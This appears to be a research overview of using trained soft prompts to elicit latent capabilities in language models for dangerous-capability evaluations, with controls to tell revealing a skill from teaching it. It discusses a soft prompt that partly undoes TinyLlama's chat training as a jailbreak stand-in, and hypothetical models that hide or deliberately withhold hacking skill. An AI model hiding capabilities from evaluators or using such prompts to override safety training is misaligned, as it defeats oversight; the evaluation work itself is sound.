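| Finding a path, 410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Chess moves, 70M | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.11 |

The first row is a control. Pythia's original training had already optimised the model to predict this kind of text, so a soft prompt should not have reduced the loss much, and it didn't. If it had, Nordby would have suspected that the model was predicting less well than it could.

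For the repetition task, Nordby trained soft prompts to make the model repeat a fixed phrase forever. One vector was almost enough for a one-token string. With the nine-token string "the great and terrible meowster jones", one vector made the 410-million-parameter model produce a jumble of the right fragments, and 64 vectors made it repeat the phrase correctly. Nordby concludes that the model has easily accessible machinery for repetition. But the soft prompt had to supply the phrase as well as the instruction to repeat it, so some of the extra vectors needed for the longer string may be due to the phrase itself.

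Predicting the token eight places ahead proved much harder. With 64 vectors, the 70-million-parameter model's loss fell from 27.8 to 9.75. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8, so the soft prompt had mostly stopped the model from giving high probability to wrong tokens. Nordby could see no obvious pattern in sample outputs from the 410-million-parameter model, and suggests that the prompt may have pushed it towards common tokens.

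For the pathfinding and chess tasks he used conditional soft prompts, in which a small neural network turns numbers describing the desired behaviour into a vector for the model's input. Gradient descent trains this network instead of the vector. In chess, the numbers are the two players' ratings, so the researcher can train on games by players of every standard and then ask for moves typical of strong players without writing the ratings as text. Each vector has its own network with 128 hidden units, so the number of trained parameters grows quickly. With two ratings as input and Pythia-70M's embedding width of 512, a single conditional vector has about 66,000 trained parameters, as many as the whole 16-vector prompt calculated earlier. A prompt of 512 such vectors has about 34 million, nearly half as many as the model itself. Researchers should therefore report a conditional prompt's parameter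 count along with its length.

In the pathfinding task, the model sees an eight-by-eight board with a start, a finish and some obstacles, and has to list the moves from start to finish. The conditions specify how many wasted and invalid moves the list should contain. With a target loss of 0.65, conditional distance was smaller for larger models. The shortest successful prompt Nordby tried had 64 vectors for the 70-million-parameter model, 16 for the 160-million-parameter model and 4 for the largest. This difference depends on the target, since one vector is enough for all three models when the target loss is 1.2.

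One sample from the largest model was a perfect solution apart from a stray line break, but another labeled a solvable board unsolvable. With a single vector, the smallest model wrote moves that were in the right format but mostly unrelated to the board. Nordby does not report how often each model found a valid path, which an evaluator would need to know before claiming that any of them could find one.

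### Lower loss without a skill

The chess results show most clearly why lower loss should not be treated as a capability. Nordby trained the prompts on games from the website Lichess, with moves written as strings such as "e2e4", and tested them on games from the following month. He tried prompts of up to 1,024 vectors. For the 70-million-parameter model, the loss fell from 2.99 with no prompt to 0.994 with 512 vectors. This means the geometric average of the probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 5 percent to about 37 percent.

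Despite this large improvement, even the best-scoring model struggled to produce valid moves. In one sample from the 160-million-parameter model with 1,024 vectors, the format was nearly right but the moves were illegal. Many other samples broke down into text that did not resemble chess. A model can cut its loss a good deal by learning that a letter from a to h usually comes before a digit from 1 to 8, without knowing where any of the pieces are. Nordby suggests that the models had no significant hidden chess ability, and that the prompts were repurposing "bits and pieces of machinery" to improve superficial features. He also allows that the models may have some ability that the prompts could not reach through this notation.

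An evaluator who looked only at the loss might conclude that the model had a hidden chess ability that took 512 vectors to elicit. Counting legal moves instead would have shown her very little ability. The same mistake could happen with hacking if a soft prompt taught the model to write code that looked like an exploit but did not run.

The saturation point is also hard to locate. Nordby puts it at around 512 vectors for the smaller model, but he tested only a few lengths, and the answer depends on ε. The loss fell by an average of about 0.004 per extra vector between 16 and 64 vectors, 0.0005 between 64 and 256, and 0.00006 between 256 and 512. By these averages, saturation occurs at about 16 vectors if ε is 0.01, 64 if it is 0.001, and 256 if it is 0.0001. An evaluator who reports a saturation point should choose ε before seeing the results and publish the whole curve.

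### Undoing chat training

Nordby's other main experiment is closer to the purpose of a safety evaluation. TinyLlama has a pretrained version, which continues text, and a chat version, which is fine-tuned to answer users as an assistant. He trained a soft prompt to make the chat version predict ordinary web text again, as a stand-in for jailbreaking (overriding a model's safety training). He also trained soft prompts on the pretrained version for comparison.

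| Version of TinyLlama | Loss with no prompt | Loss with 64 vectors | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 2.3097 | 2.2848 | 0.0249 |
| Chat | 2.3342 | 2.2935 | 0.0407 |
| Gap between them | 0.0245 | 0.0087 | |

Without a prompt, the chat version trailed the pretrained version by 0.0245. When both had 64-vector prompts, it trailed by 0.0087, so the soft prompts closed about 64 percent of the gap.

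A fair comparison gives a soft prompt to both the chat version and the pretrained version, because a prompt can help either one adapt to new text. Nordby's web text differed somewhat from the text on which TinyLlama was originally trained, and a prompt lowered the pretrained version's loss by 0.0249 even though it had no chat training to undo. Allowing for this benefit leaves only 0.0158 of the chat version's improvement to count towards closing the gap. If only the chat version were prompted, its loss of 2.2935 would be lower than the pretrained version's 2.3097, and the prompt would seem to have reversed 166 percent of the increase in loss from chat training.

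The same problem could arise in a test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer trains a model to hide its hacking ability, and an evaluator compares the soft-prompted model with an earlier, unprompted version. The soft prompt may raise the score by teaching the model the format of the exercises, which would have helped the earlier version just as much. The evaluator therefore needs to train a separate soft prompt for each version, both of the same length.

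The 64 percent figure is shaky. The gap closed by 54 percent with one vector, 37 percent with four and 61 percent with sixteen. The single vector made both versions worse than having no prompt, and it raised the pretrained version's loss by 0.0326, which is more than the whole gap of 0.0245. Imperfect training can therefore shift the loss by more than the quantity Nordby was trying to measure. He would need several seeds for each version to show that the percentage was stable.

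The samples suggest a partial reversal as well. The soft-prompted chat version was still much more likely than the pretrained one to slip into dialogue, which Nordby attributes to the small amount of dialogue in his training text. It was also much more willing than the original chat version to behave questionably as an assistant. He takes the experiment as further support for the view that fine-tuning is often shallow and that an input can undo it. The results suggest this for a small chat model, but they provide little evidence about a large model whose developer has trained it extensively to refuse harmful requests.

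### Recognising a bad run

Several of the losses in Nordby's tables look more like training failures than properties of the models. Evaluators should check their own runs for the same signs.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A longer prompt does worse than a shorter one | The longer prompt needs more training or a different learning rate | Train it for longer, at several learning rates |
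| The loss is still falling when training stops | The run was too short | Continue until the loss on the selection set stays flat |
| Seeds give very different scores | The result depends heavily on the starting values | Use more seeds, or Li and Liang's additional network |
| The loss jumps up during training | The learning rate is too high or the batches are too small | Lower the rate or use larger batches |
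| The prompt does worse than no prompt | Training has not yet undone the disturbance caused by the new vectors | Keep training, and try other starting values |
| An easier version of the task gets a worse result | One of the runs has failed | Repeat both versions with new seeds |

In the pathfinding task, both of the larger models did worse with 64 vectors than with 16. For the largest model, the loss was 0.588 with 64 vectors and 0.544 with 16. Nordby thinks overfitting is unlikely and suspects that he stopped training too early, because most of the larger models' losses were still falling. If longer prompts take longer to train but every prompt gets the same number of steps, the curve of loss against prompt length will flatten or turn upwards too soon, even when extra vectors could have helped.

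However, more training does not always bring a longer prompt up to the performance of a shorter one. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) tests how well soft prompts transfer between models, and compares lengths from 5 to 200 vectors on four classification tasks. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 75.95 percent with 5 vectors to 83.65 percent with 100, then fell to 79.92 percent with 200. On two of the other tasks, 200 vectors gave the best result. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the longest prompt she can train will work best.

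On the repetition task, the 410-million-parameter model with 16 vectors had a loss of 1.40 on the five-token string and only 0.557 on the nine-token string. It is hard to believe that the shorter string was more distant from the model. Nordby reports sudden jumps in the loss on this task even after he increased the batch size from 32 to 256, and he thinks better settings would very likely have removed the anomaly.

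A wide spread between seeds matters most when the evaluator has to interpret a low score. Suppose the model solves 11, 14, 12, 60 and 15 percent of the exercises with soft prompts trained from five different seeds. She would have missed the 60 if she had stopped after three seeds, and a sixth might do better still. With such a spread, she should put very little weight on a failure at another length, because she may not have found a good prompt of that length.

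### Comparing lengths between models

Nordby hopes that evaluators will use conditional distance to monitor how accessible dangerous behaviours become as models grow. His pathfinding results fit the pattern of larger models needing shorter prompts, as do Lester and colleagues' T5 results. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) summarises the T5 results: performance stopped improving at 20 vectors for T5-large and at 5 for the bigger T5-XL, while the largest T5 did equally well with 5 or 150.

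A single vector can hold more text in some models than in others, however. Larger models usually have wider embeddings, so each vector contains more numbers, and some models also make better use of those numbers. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text they could store in one trained vector. They froze the model and trained the vector until the model could correctly predict at least 99 percent of the tokens in a book passage, given the preceding tokens. The longest passage was 80 tokens for Pythia-160M, 96 for Pythia-410M and 1,568 for Llama-3.1-8B. Size was not the only influence, since Llama-3.2-1B stored 512 tokens and the larger Pythia-2.8B only 128.

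In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector can hold the equivalent of a thousand words of text, enough for detailed instructions or several worked examples. That makes a behaviour's being produced by one vector weaker evidence that it is natural to the model. If the number of vectors needed drops from 16 to one between two generations of a model, the behaviour could have become more accessible, or each vector could now carry more information.

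The same experiment also suggests that Nordby's distances are too long. Kuratov and colleagues got Pythia-410M to produce 96 tokens from a single vector, while Nordby could not get the same model to repeat nine tokens with one. His task was harder in one respect, because his soft prompt had to work after many different pieces of text and keep the repetition going. But much of the difference probably comes from his limited training.

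Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, give a theoretical reason for capacity to vary. A model works with limited numerical precision, so it can distinguish only a finite number of soft prompts and therefore produce only a finite number of texts from them. For a soft prompt of *n* vectors, the longest length ℓ at which the model could still produce every possible text satisfies

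$$\ell \le n \cdot \frac{d \,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}$$

Here *V* is the vocabulary size, *r* is the maximum size of an embedding, and ε is now the smallest difference between inputs that the model can distinguish. The limit is proportional to both the number of vectors and their width. In experiments with one to five vectors on models of up to three billion parameters, the length of text that a prompt could reproduce grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, but it was about 8 to 20 times shorter than the limit given by the simplest version of the calculation. The formula is therefore a poor way to convert lengths from one model to another, although it shows why they need converting.

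As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of Nordby's experiments using larger models. Meyer and colleagues trained soft prompts on models nearly three times the size of TinyLlama, but their aim was to make the models reproduce given texts, not to bring out skills. Nobody has yet shown that conditional distance predicts how easily someone could elicit a dangerous behaviour from a frontier model.

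For now, the safest use of prompt length is to compare tasks within a single model. If hacking exercises need 200 vectors and ordinary programming exercises need two on the same model, with similar data and thorough training for both, the difference probably has something to do with the tasks. For comparisons between models, an evaluator should at least report the embedding width and the total number of trained parameters alongside the length. She could also measure how much text one vector holds in each model, as Kuratov and colleagues did, to see whether a shorter prompt carries less information.

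## Checking whether the prompt revealed the skill or taught it

A vector that can hold a thousand words of text can hold lessons as well as instructions. So when the evaluator's soft prompt raises the score on held-out hacking exercises to 60 percent, the model may already have had the skill, or the prompt may have supplied it. Researchers measuring factual knowledge in language models encountered this problem in 2021. They worked with small models and simple questions, but most of their controls would also suit a test for dangerous capabilities.

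### Predicting facts from other facts

LAMA, a 2019 benchmark, consists of fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Its creators treated a model's accuracy as a lower bound on the facts it had stored, because better-worded sentences might bring out more of them. Other researchers then tried to raise the bound by searching for better wording, guided by a separate set of facts.

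Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the prompt's wording with trained vectors, a method they called OptiPrompt. They tried it on BERT, a model with 110 million weights that fills in missing words. For each of 41 relations, such as place of birth or native language, they trained a soft prompt on 800 facts and tested it on up to 1,000 others. BERT got 31.1 percent of the answers right with handwritten prompts, 42.2 percent with AutoPrompt, which searches for real tokens, and 48.6 percent with OptiPrompt.

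If accuracy is a lower bound on knowledge, BERT knew at least 6.4 percentage points more of these facts than AutoPrompt had shown. But the researchers noticed that the facts follow patterns, which a prompt could learn from the training facts. For example, the answer to 72 percent of the questions about continents is Antarctica. A prompt could use such patterns on the test even though the training and test facts did not overlap, and learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone work out where John Donne was born.

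They first measured how many questions these patterns could answer without a language model. A program that always gave the most common training answer for the relation scored 17.3 percent. A naive Bayes classifier, which also counts how often each answer goes with each word in the subject's name, scored 24.6 percent. It reached 62 percent on questions about manufacturers, because product names such as BMW M Coupe and Chevrolet Impala include the maker's name. It reached 59.6 percent on questions about membership, apparently because it had learned that subjects with "football" in their names probably belong to FIFA.

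To find out whether soft prompts pick up such patterns, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and trained new soft prompts. The randomized network had no learned facts to draw on, but it still got 19.9 percent of the answers right, compared with 50.8 percent for the original BERT on the same slightly reduced test. Nearly all its correct answers came from repeating the most common answer.

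In another control they randomised only the embeddings and kept BERT's trained inner layers. The soft prompts then learned subtler rules on some relations. With these prompts, the model got 45.8 percent of the membership questions right, and the most common answer accounted for only 2.2 points of that.

AutoPrompt appears to learn from the training facts, even though it got nothing right with the fully random network. With the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held made BERT answer "bishop" to every question. Even a tiny change to an English sentence can have some of this effect. When an earlier search method changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", BERT's share of "bishop" answers rose from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, though only 27.3 percent of the people in the test were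 bishops.

Finally, the researchers divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. They called a fact easy if the naive Bayes classifier got it right, or if BERT did after they had randomised its weights or embeddings and fine-tuned it on the training facts.

| Prompt | All facts | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
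| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten sentences by 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its advantage probably came from the training data. OptiPrompt beat AutoPrompt by 7.4 points on the easy facts and 6.3 on the hard ones, which suggests that its trained vectors did bring out some facts that BERT had stored.

The division into easy and hard facts is rough, though. With the handwritten sentences, which used no training data, the model got 41.5 percent of the easy facts right, so an easy fact is not necessarily one that the prompt taught. Some of the hard facts may follow patterns that the simpler programs missed. OptiPrompt also made mistakes that show the influence of its training, such as placing Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

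Questions about capital cities are a useful comparison because the training facts were almost no help in predicting the answers, and the naive Bayes classifier scored 0.3 percent. The handwritten sentences did best, with 68.0 percent against OptiPrompt's 59.6. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that gradient descent has trouble finding them. This group has only two relations, so the comparison can't prove much, but it fits the view that a good part of trained prompts' advantage comes from clues to the answers in the training data.

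The 48.6 percent is therefore a lower bound on what BERT can do with the help of several hundred similar facts, not on what it knew beforehand.

### What an untrained network can and cannot show

A network with random weights is an attractive control because any success must come from training the prompt, but experiments on such networks have had very different results.

Genewein and colleagues trained six-vector soft prompts to make a small transformer with random weights predict coin flips. In one task, every sequence came from a coin with its own unknown bias, so a good predictor had to track the share of heads so far. In another, each coin favoured either heads or tails by four to one, and the network had to work out which. With a soft prompt, the untrained network came close to the best possible predictions on both tasks.

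*Probing via Prompting*, by contrast, tested five tasks in which the model had to label parts of a sentence, and found that trained prefixes did very little for a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. When labelling parts of speech, the prefix reached 94.28 percent accuracy with the real GPT-2 and 13.14 percent with the random copy. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 12.58 percent. When labelling names of people, places and organisations, the random copy scored exactly the same as always choosing the most common label.

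Differences between the tasks probably explain this. A coin-flip sequence has only two symbols, and the best prediction depends on little more than the proportion of heads. An attention layer takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, so even a random one can supply something close to that proportion. To label parts of speech, the prefix had to get information about thousands of words through twelve random layers and match it to 48 labels. The researchers suggest that noise in a random network makes a task harder to learn.

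The training and the networks differed too. Genewein and colleagues used 256,000 sequences of one simple kind, while the GPT-2 prefixes were trained with one pass through 116,000 varied examples. Soft prompts also had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network, even on the coin-flip tasks. So if a soft prompt gets nothing from a random network, that may be due more to the network than to the prompt.

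Another experiment in *Probing via Prompting* shows how misleading such a failure can be. The researchers gave every distinct word a random part of speech, so that "brand", for instance, might always count as a verb. GPT-2 could not have learned these invented labels in its original training. A trained prefix still got 74.48 percent of them right with the real GPT-2, but only 7.66 percent with the random copy, about one point more than always guessing the most common label would have scored.

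So a prompt can teach a trained network much that it cannot teach a random one. The prefix in this experiment had 200 positions and supplied vectors to every layer, so it had far more trainable parameters than a 16-vector soft prompt at the input. A short soft prompt might teach much less, but an evaluator would have to test that on the trained model.

### Frozen weights and held-out questions

Nordby's case for soft prompts rests largely on their leaving the model's weights unchanged, but the soft prompt itself could store the answers it was trained on. If an evaluator trains a 16-vector soft prompt on 500 four-option multiple-choice questions about hacking, the answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or two bits per question. The soft prompt has 65,536 trainable numbers, as in the earlier example, so it would need to store only about one bit for every 65 numbers to hold all the answers.

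Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They measured this for a model's weights, so the figure may not hold for soft prompts. If it did, this prompt could hold about 131,000 bits, 131 times the information in the answers. Kuratov and colleagues' results also suggest that the prompt has room for the answers. Written as a list of letters, the answers would take up only 500 tokens, about a third of what Kuratov and colleagues stored in one vector for Llama-3.1-8B.

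Freezing the model's weights keeps training from changing them, but the soft prompt could still learn the answers. The evaluator tests the model and the prompt together, so correct answers could come from the prompt.

Held-out questions test for the simplest problem, which is that the prompt may have memorised the training answers. Memorising 500 answers would not help with 200 new questions unless some of them closely resembled the old ones. If the model scores 60 percent on the new questions, it must be using something that also works beyond the training questions.

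A soft prompt may solve held-out exercises by storing a pattern that runs through the whole collection. Suppose half of the hacking exercises contain the same kind of buffer overflow, and nearly the same exploit works on all of them. A soft prompt that stores the exploit could solve many held-out exercises even if the model doesn't understand why the exploit works. The vectors could also store a useful general lesson, such as where programmers tend to forget to check the length of an input. The model would then be better at hacking, but the improvement would come from training on the exercises rather than from a skill it already had. None of LAMA's test facts were used to train the soft prompts, yet patterns in the training facts still accounted for many of the correct answers.

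### How little training is enough

The amount of training may help show whether the prompt revealed a skill or taught it, since a model probably needs less training to show a skill it already has than to learn a new one. Several papers apply this idea, mostly by studying changes to the weights.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how many parameters have to change to recover the gains from fine-tuning. The researchers trained a small number of randomly chosen parameters and froze the rest. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share recovered fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

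By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a hundred numbers would hold about 200 bits, enough to store 25 characters of plain text. If such a small change greatly improves the model's performance, the model probably already had most of what it needed. But some of the improvement could come from learning to put answers in the expected format, which takes little information and isn't evidence of a dangerous skill.

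The 16-vector soft prompt has several times as many trainable numbers as the researchers needed to recover much of the hidden capability. An evaluator who wants stronger evidence could freeze most of these numbers at their starting values and train only a hundred. This might not work as well as training a hundred parameters inside the model, but if it succeeded, it would be harder to argue that the prompt had taught the skill.

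### Measuring what training added

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the information that training took from the data instead of counting the parameters that could store it. The measure relies on using predictions to shorten messages. Two people with the same model can agree on a code that uses short messages for likely answers and long ones for unlikely answers. An answer with a probability of one in four takes two bits to send, and one with a probability of 81 percent takes about 0.3 bits. The number of bits equals the model's loss on the answer, measured in bits.

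Suppose the sender transmits the answers to the training questions one at a time. After each answer, both people train their copies of the model on it in exactly the same way, so the next message may be shorter. Excess description length, or EDL, is the number of bits this process takes beyond what the fully trained model would need for the same number of new answers:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\,\right]$$

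Here ℓ is the loss on question $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, just before the model trains on it. The weights at that point, $\theta_{i-1}$, come from training on the previous *i* − 1 examples. The last term is the final model's average loss on a held-out test set. Training may make several more passes through the data, but the sum uses only the losses from the first pass.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2.0 bits, and both finish with a loss of 0.3 bits on new questions. The first model's losses on the first three questions are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7 bits, and its loss stays at 0.3 from then on. The second model's loss falls evenly over all 1,000 questions.

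| | Fast improvement | Steady improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to send the answers during training | 303 | about 1,150 |
| Bits the final model would need for 1,000 new answers | 300 | 300 |
| Excess description length | 3 | about 850 |

An evaluator who looked only at the final scores would see no difference between the two models. The excess shows that the first model needed very little from the data, as one would expect if it already knew the subject and only had to learn what kind of answer was required. The second model kept learning something useful from the data until the end.

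Three bits can enable a model to answer thousands of questions correctly because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, an example can settle which task the user has in mind. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". A single example with a number for an answer shows which kind of reply the user wants, and the model can then use arithmetic it has already learned.

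A skill with many parts can take more examples to teach. If the exercises involve 20 equally common kinds of software flaw, an evaluator would need to draw about 72 exercises on average to see every kind. A model that is new to these flaws will keep failing on the kinds missing from its training examples until those examples cover most of the 20. Donoway and colleagues use this problem to explain why the excess per example can rise at first when a model is learning something new. When training brings out an existing skill, they expect the excess per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows. In the fast case above, it would fall from 0.3 bits with 10 questions to 0.003 bits with 1,000.

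### Evidence for the measure

The paper supports this contrast with theory and simplified examples, and previews experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In one kind of experiment, the researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The earlier training cut that amount roughly 10- to 100-fold and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. This is good evidence because the researchers had taught the model the skill themselves. In another experiment, they shuffled the training answers, and the excess fell almost to zero.

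*Bits That Count* (2026) tests the measure more fully, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to elicit much of the model's best performance.

However, a small excess does not always mean that the model already had the skill. If 72 percent of the answers are "Antarctica", a model can learn to give that answer from a handful of examples. The excess would be small and the score would be high, but the model would not have shown any knowledge of geography. Donoway and colleagues stress that the measure captures how much predictions improved, but not whether the improvement came from understanding or a superficial pattern.

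They also advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Otherwise the measurement mixes learning the format with learning the skill. This is simple for multiple-choice questions but harder for hacking, where a written exploit may be hundreds of tokens long and much of the loss reflects the author's style. An evaluator could instead have the model name the flaw or report a secret string from the target computer, and measure the loss on only those tokens.

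### Applying the measure to soft prompts

In these experiments, training changes the model's weights. The formula requires only a record of losses, so an evaluator could also calculate the excess for a soft prompt by replacing θ with the prompt's vectors. This would extend the published work, and some features of soft prompts could distort the result.

Soft prompts often train slowly. If the vectors need 500 training questions to become useful, the excess will run to hundreds of bits even when the model already had the relevant knowledge. Newly inserted vectors may also disturb the model and make its first predictions worse than with no prompt. A small excess would therefore be more informative than a large one.

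Batch size matters too. Every example in a batch is counted at its loss before the update, so with batches of 256 the fast model in the invented example would have an excess of at least 256 × 1.7, or 435 bits, and much of its contrast with the steady model would disappear. The evaluator should use very small batches at the start and keep the same settings for every task she compares.

She should also be careful with the thresholds from Donoway and colleagues, which are limits on a method's capacity and do not classify a task as elicitation or teaching. They report that methods with few trainable parameters, such as LoRA, start to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per parameter for elicitation, and above 1 bit per parameter for teaching. In the invented example, the steady model's 850 bits would come to 0.013 bits for each of a soft prompt's 65,536 numbers. That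 is within the range for elicitation, although the example was meant to represent teaching.

It would be better to calibrate the measure on the model being evaluated. The evaluator could train one soft prompt for a skill the model plainly has, such as ordinary programming, and another for a rule she has invented, which the model cannot know. If the excess is 40 bits for programming, 900 for the invented rule and 60 for hacking, the hacking result looks like elicitation. If the excess for programming is 800 bits, the measure does not distinguish skills the model already had from those the prompt taught it, and she should not rely on it.

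### Trying the original model more often

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, look at the answers a model could already produce instead of the information in the training data. They describe training as a change in the probabilities of possible responses. If $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*, the probability after training is

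$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_0(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left[-\frac{E(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Li and Liu call the term *E* energy, by analogy with physics, and it is lower for responses that the training favours. The number β controls how closely the trained model must resemble the original, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model writes a working exploit once in 1,000 attempts and a particular broken one the other 999 times. Training makes the two equally likely when the working exploit's energy is lower by 6.9 times β, because the natural logarithm of 999 is 6.9. A somewhat larger difference makes the working exploit far more likely than the broken one. The score can therefore jump from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent even though the original model could already write the exploit.

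Multiplying a response's original probability cannot raise it above zero if it started there, but language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so this is not a practical way to separate revealing a skill from teaching it. Li and Liu instead ask what the model can produce with a limited number of attempts and a limited amount of computing, and call this its accessible support. Training counts as elicitation if it makes those responses more reliable, and as creation if it brings new responses within reach.

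They distinguish four situations. The original model may already give the right response regularly, or rarely but often enough to turn up in repeated attempts. Both are elicitation. In the third, the model has to get through a series of unlikely steps, which may take a search procedure or outside tools. In the fourth, it has no practical way to reach the response without new information.

An evaluator can check this by running the original model, without the soft prompt, 200 times on every held-out exercise. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving an exercise in one attempt has about an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 200. Suppose the model solves 120 exercises with the soft prompt, and solves 100 of those at least once without it. For these 100 exercises, the prompt has mostly made an existing ability more reliable.

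This check only works if the model cannot succeed by luck. On a question with four options, ten random guesses have a 94 percent chance of including the right answer. Working exploits are much harder to produce by accident, so hacking exercises suit the method well.

If the original model never succeeds, the result is much less clear. A model that refuses every request or deliberately withholds a skill could fail all 200 attempts, and evaluators are most likely to want a soft prompt in these cases. The line between revealing a skill and teaching it also depends on the number of attempts, since a response that never appears in 200 may appear in 20,000. Li and Liu's paper is theoretical, reports no experiments of its own, and discusses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rather than soft prompts.

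### Controls an evaluator should run

Each control below repeats the soft-prompt training with one thing changed. The evaluator should keep the prompt length the same and put as much effort into choosing learning rates and seeds as she did for the main result. Otherwise a control may fail only because she trained it badly.

| Control | If the score is high | If the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly initialised copy of the model | The data and the prompt are enough, so the main score is not evidence of a hidden skill | Weak evidence against teaching, because trained networks learn more from prompts |
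| Shuffled answers in the training set | Common answers, format or a general push to attempt the task explain the improvement | The match between questions and answers mattered, but it could have taught the skill or revealed it |
| A weaker or earlier model | The training may supply the skill, or the other model may have had it too | The main model contributed something, though this could be an ability to learn faster |
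| Training on some topics and testing on others | The prompt did more than store tricks for particular topics | The prompt may have taught such tricks, or it may be too narrow to bring out a wider skill |
| Training on different amounts of data | If a few examples are enough, the prompt probably revealed the skill | If the score rises only with much more data, teaching is more likely, unless small training sets caused the failures |

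For hacking exercises with written solutions, she can train the soft prompt on shuffled answers, pairing each exercise with the solution to a different one. Suppose the model still solves 50 percent of the held-out exercises. Random guessing cannot produce working exploits, and the training data didn't show which solution belonged to which exercise, so the model must have contributed most of the skill, unless the exploits are so alike that one works on nearly every exercise. With multiple-choice questions, a high score would more likely mean that one option was correct too often.

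A low score after shuffling is harder to interpret because the training rewards the model for answers that don't fit the question, which could suppress a skill the model has. So it's also worth testing an invented rule that stays the same throughout, as *Probing via Prompting* did with its random parts of speech. The evaluator might make up a small programming language and ask the model to predict what short programs in it will print. If 2,000 examples are enough for the soft prompt to teach this, they may also be enough to teach some hacking.

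The best weaker model is an earlier version of the same one, saved before it trained on much computer code. Its embeddings have the same width, so a prompt of the same length has the same number of trainable values. A smaller model from the same family is a reasonable substitute. Zhong and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT in this way, the larger with 330 million weights. OptiPrompt scored 52.7 percent with the larger version and 50.8 percent with the smaller. With random weights, the larger version did slightly worse, at 19.3 percent against 19.9, so they saw no sign that it was better at learning from the training facts. They concluded that it might have stored one or two percent more of the facts.

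The evaluator can divide the exercises by topic, for example by training the prompt on buffer overflows and testing it on flaws in websites. The coin-flip experiments suggest that testing outside the training conditions can help show whether the prompt revealed a skill or taught it. Genewein and colleagues trained all their soft prompts on sequences of 50 flips and tested them on sequences of up to 200. On a pretrained transformer, a prompt for a single biased coin lost only a little accuracy on the longer sequences. On the untrained transformer, performance deteriorated rapidly after 50 flips. The comparison is imperfect because the target tasks differed, but a prompt that draws on a skill the model already had is more likely to work in unfamiliar conditions.

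To plot score against the amount of training data, she could train on 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 2,000 exercises, using several random selections for the smaller sizes. Each run should continue until its score on the selection set stops improving, which avoids some of the trouble that slow training causes for excess description length. One exercise can still teach a complete technique, so she should check whether the solutions in a small training set would work on the test exercises with minor changes.

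Suppose the evaluator's soft prompt scores 60 percent when trained on all 2,000 exercises and 52 percent when trained on only ten. It scores 50 percent on kinds of flaw absent from the training set. An earlier version of the model never gets above 5 percent with the same training, and the random copy solves nothing. These results would be good evidence that the model already had most of the skill, since ten solutions are unlikely to teach a model to exploit flaws that none of them contain.

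If instead the earlier version scores 55 percent, the score on unfamiliar flaws is 8 percent, and the curve is still rising at 2,000 exercises, the training has probably taught the model a good deal. The random copy would still solve nothing, so that control should never be used alone. The evaluator could report that someone with the weights and similar exercises can reach 60 percent, which may be alarming enough, but she should not claim to have found a hidden capability.

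## Why a soft prompt can miss a capability

The controls in the hacking example keep the evaluator from crediting the model with a skill that came from her training data. She can also miss a skill that the model does have. If the model completes only 3 percent of the exercises with her best soft prompt, it may be unable to hack, or it may have a skill that none of her soft prompts elicited.

### Is a trained model transparent to gradient descent?

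Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide features of its implementation from a soft prompt. Such training works only if every step from input to output is differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in one number has a calculable effect on the next. The same calculation can continue back past the first layer to the input vectors. Nordby considers the model necessarily transparent to the optimizer that trained it, even if someone typing questions can't see how it works.

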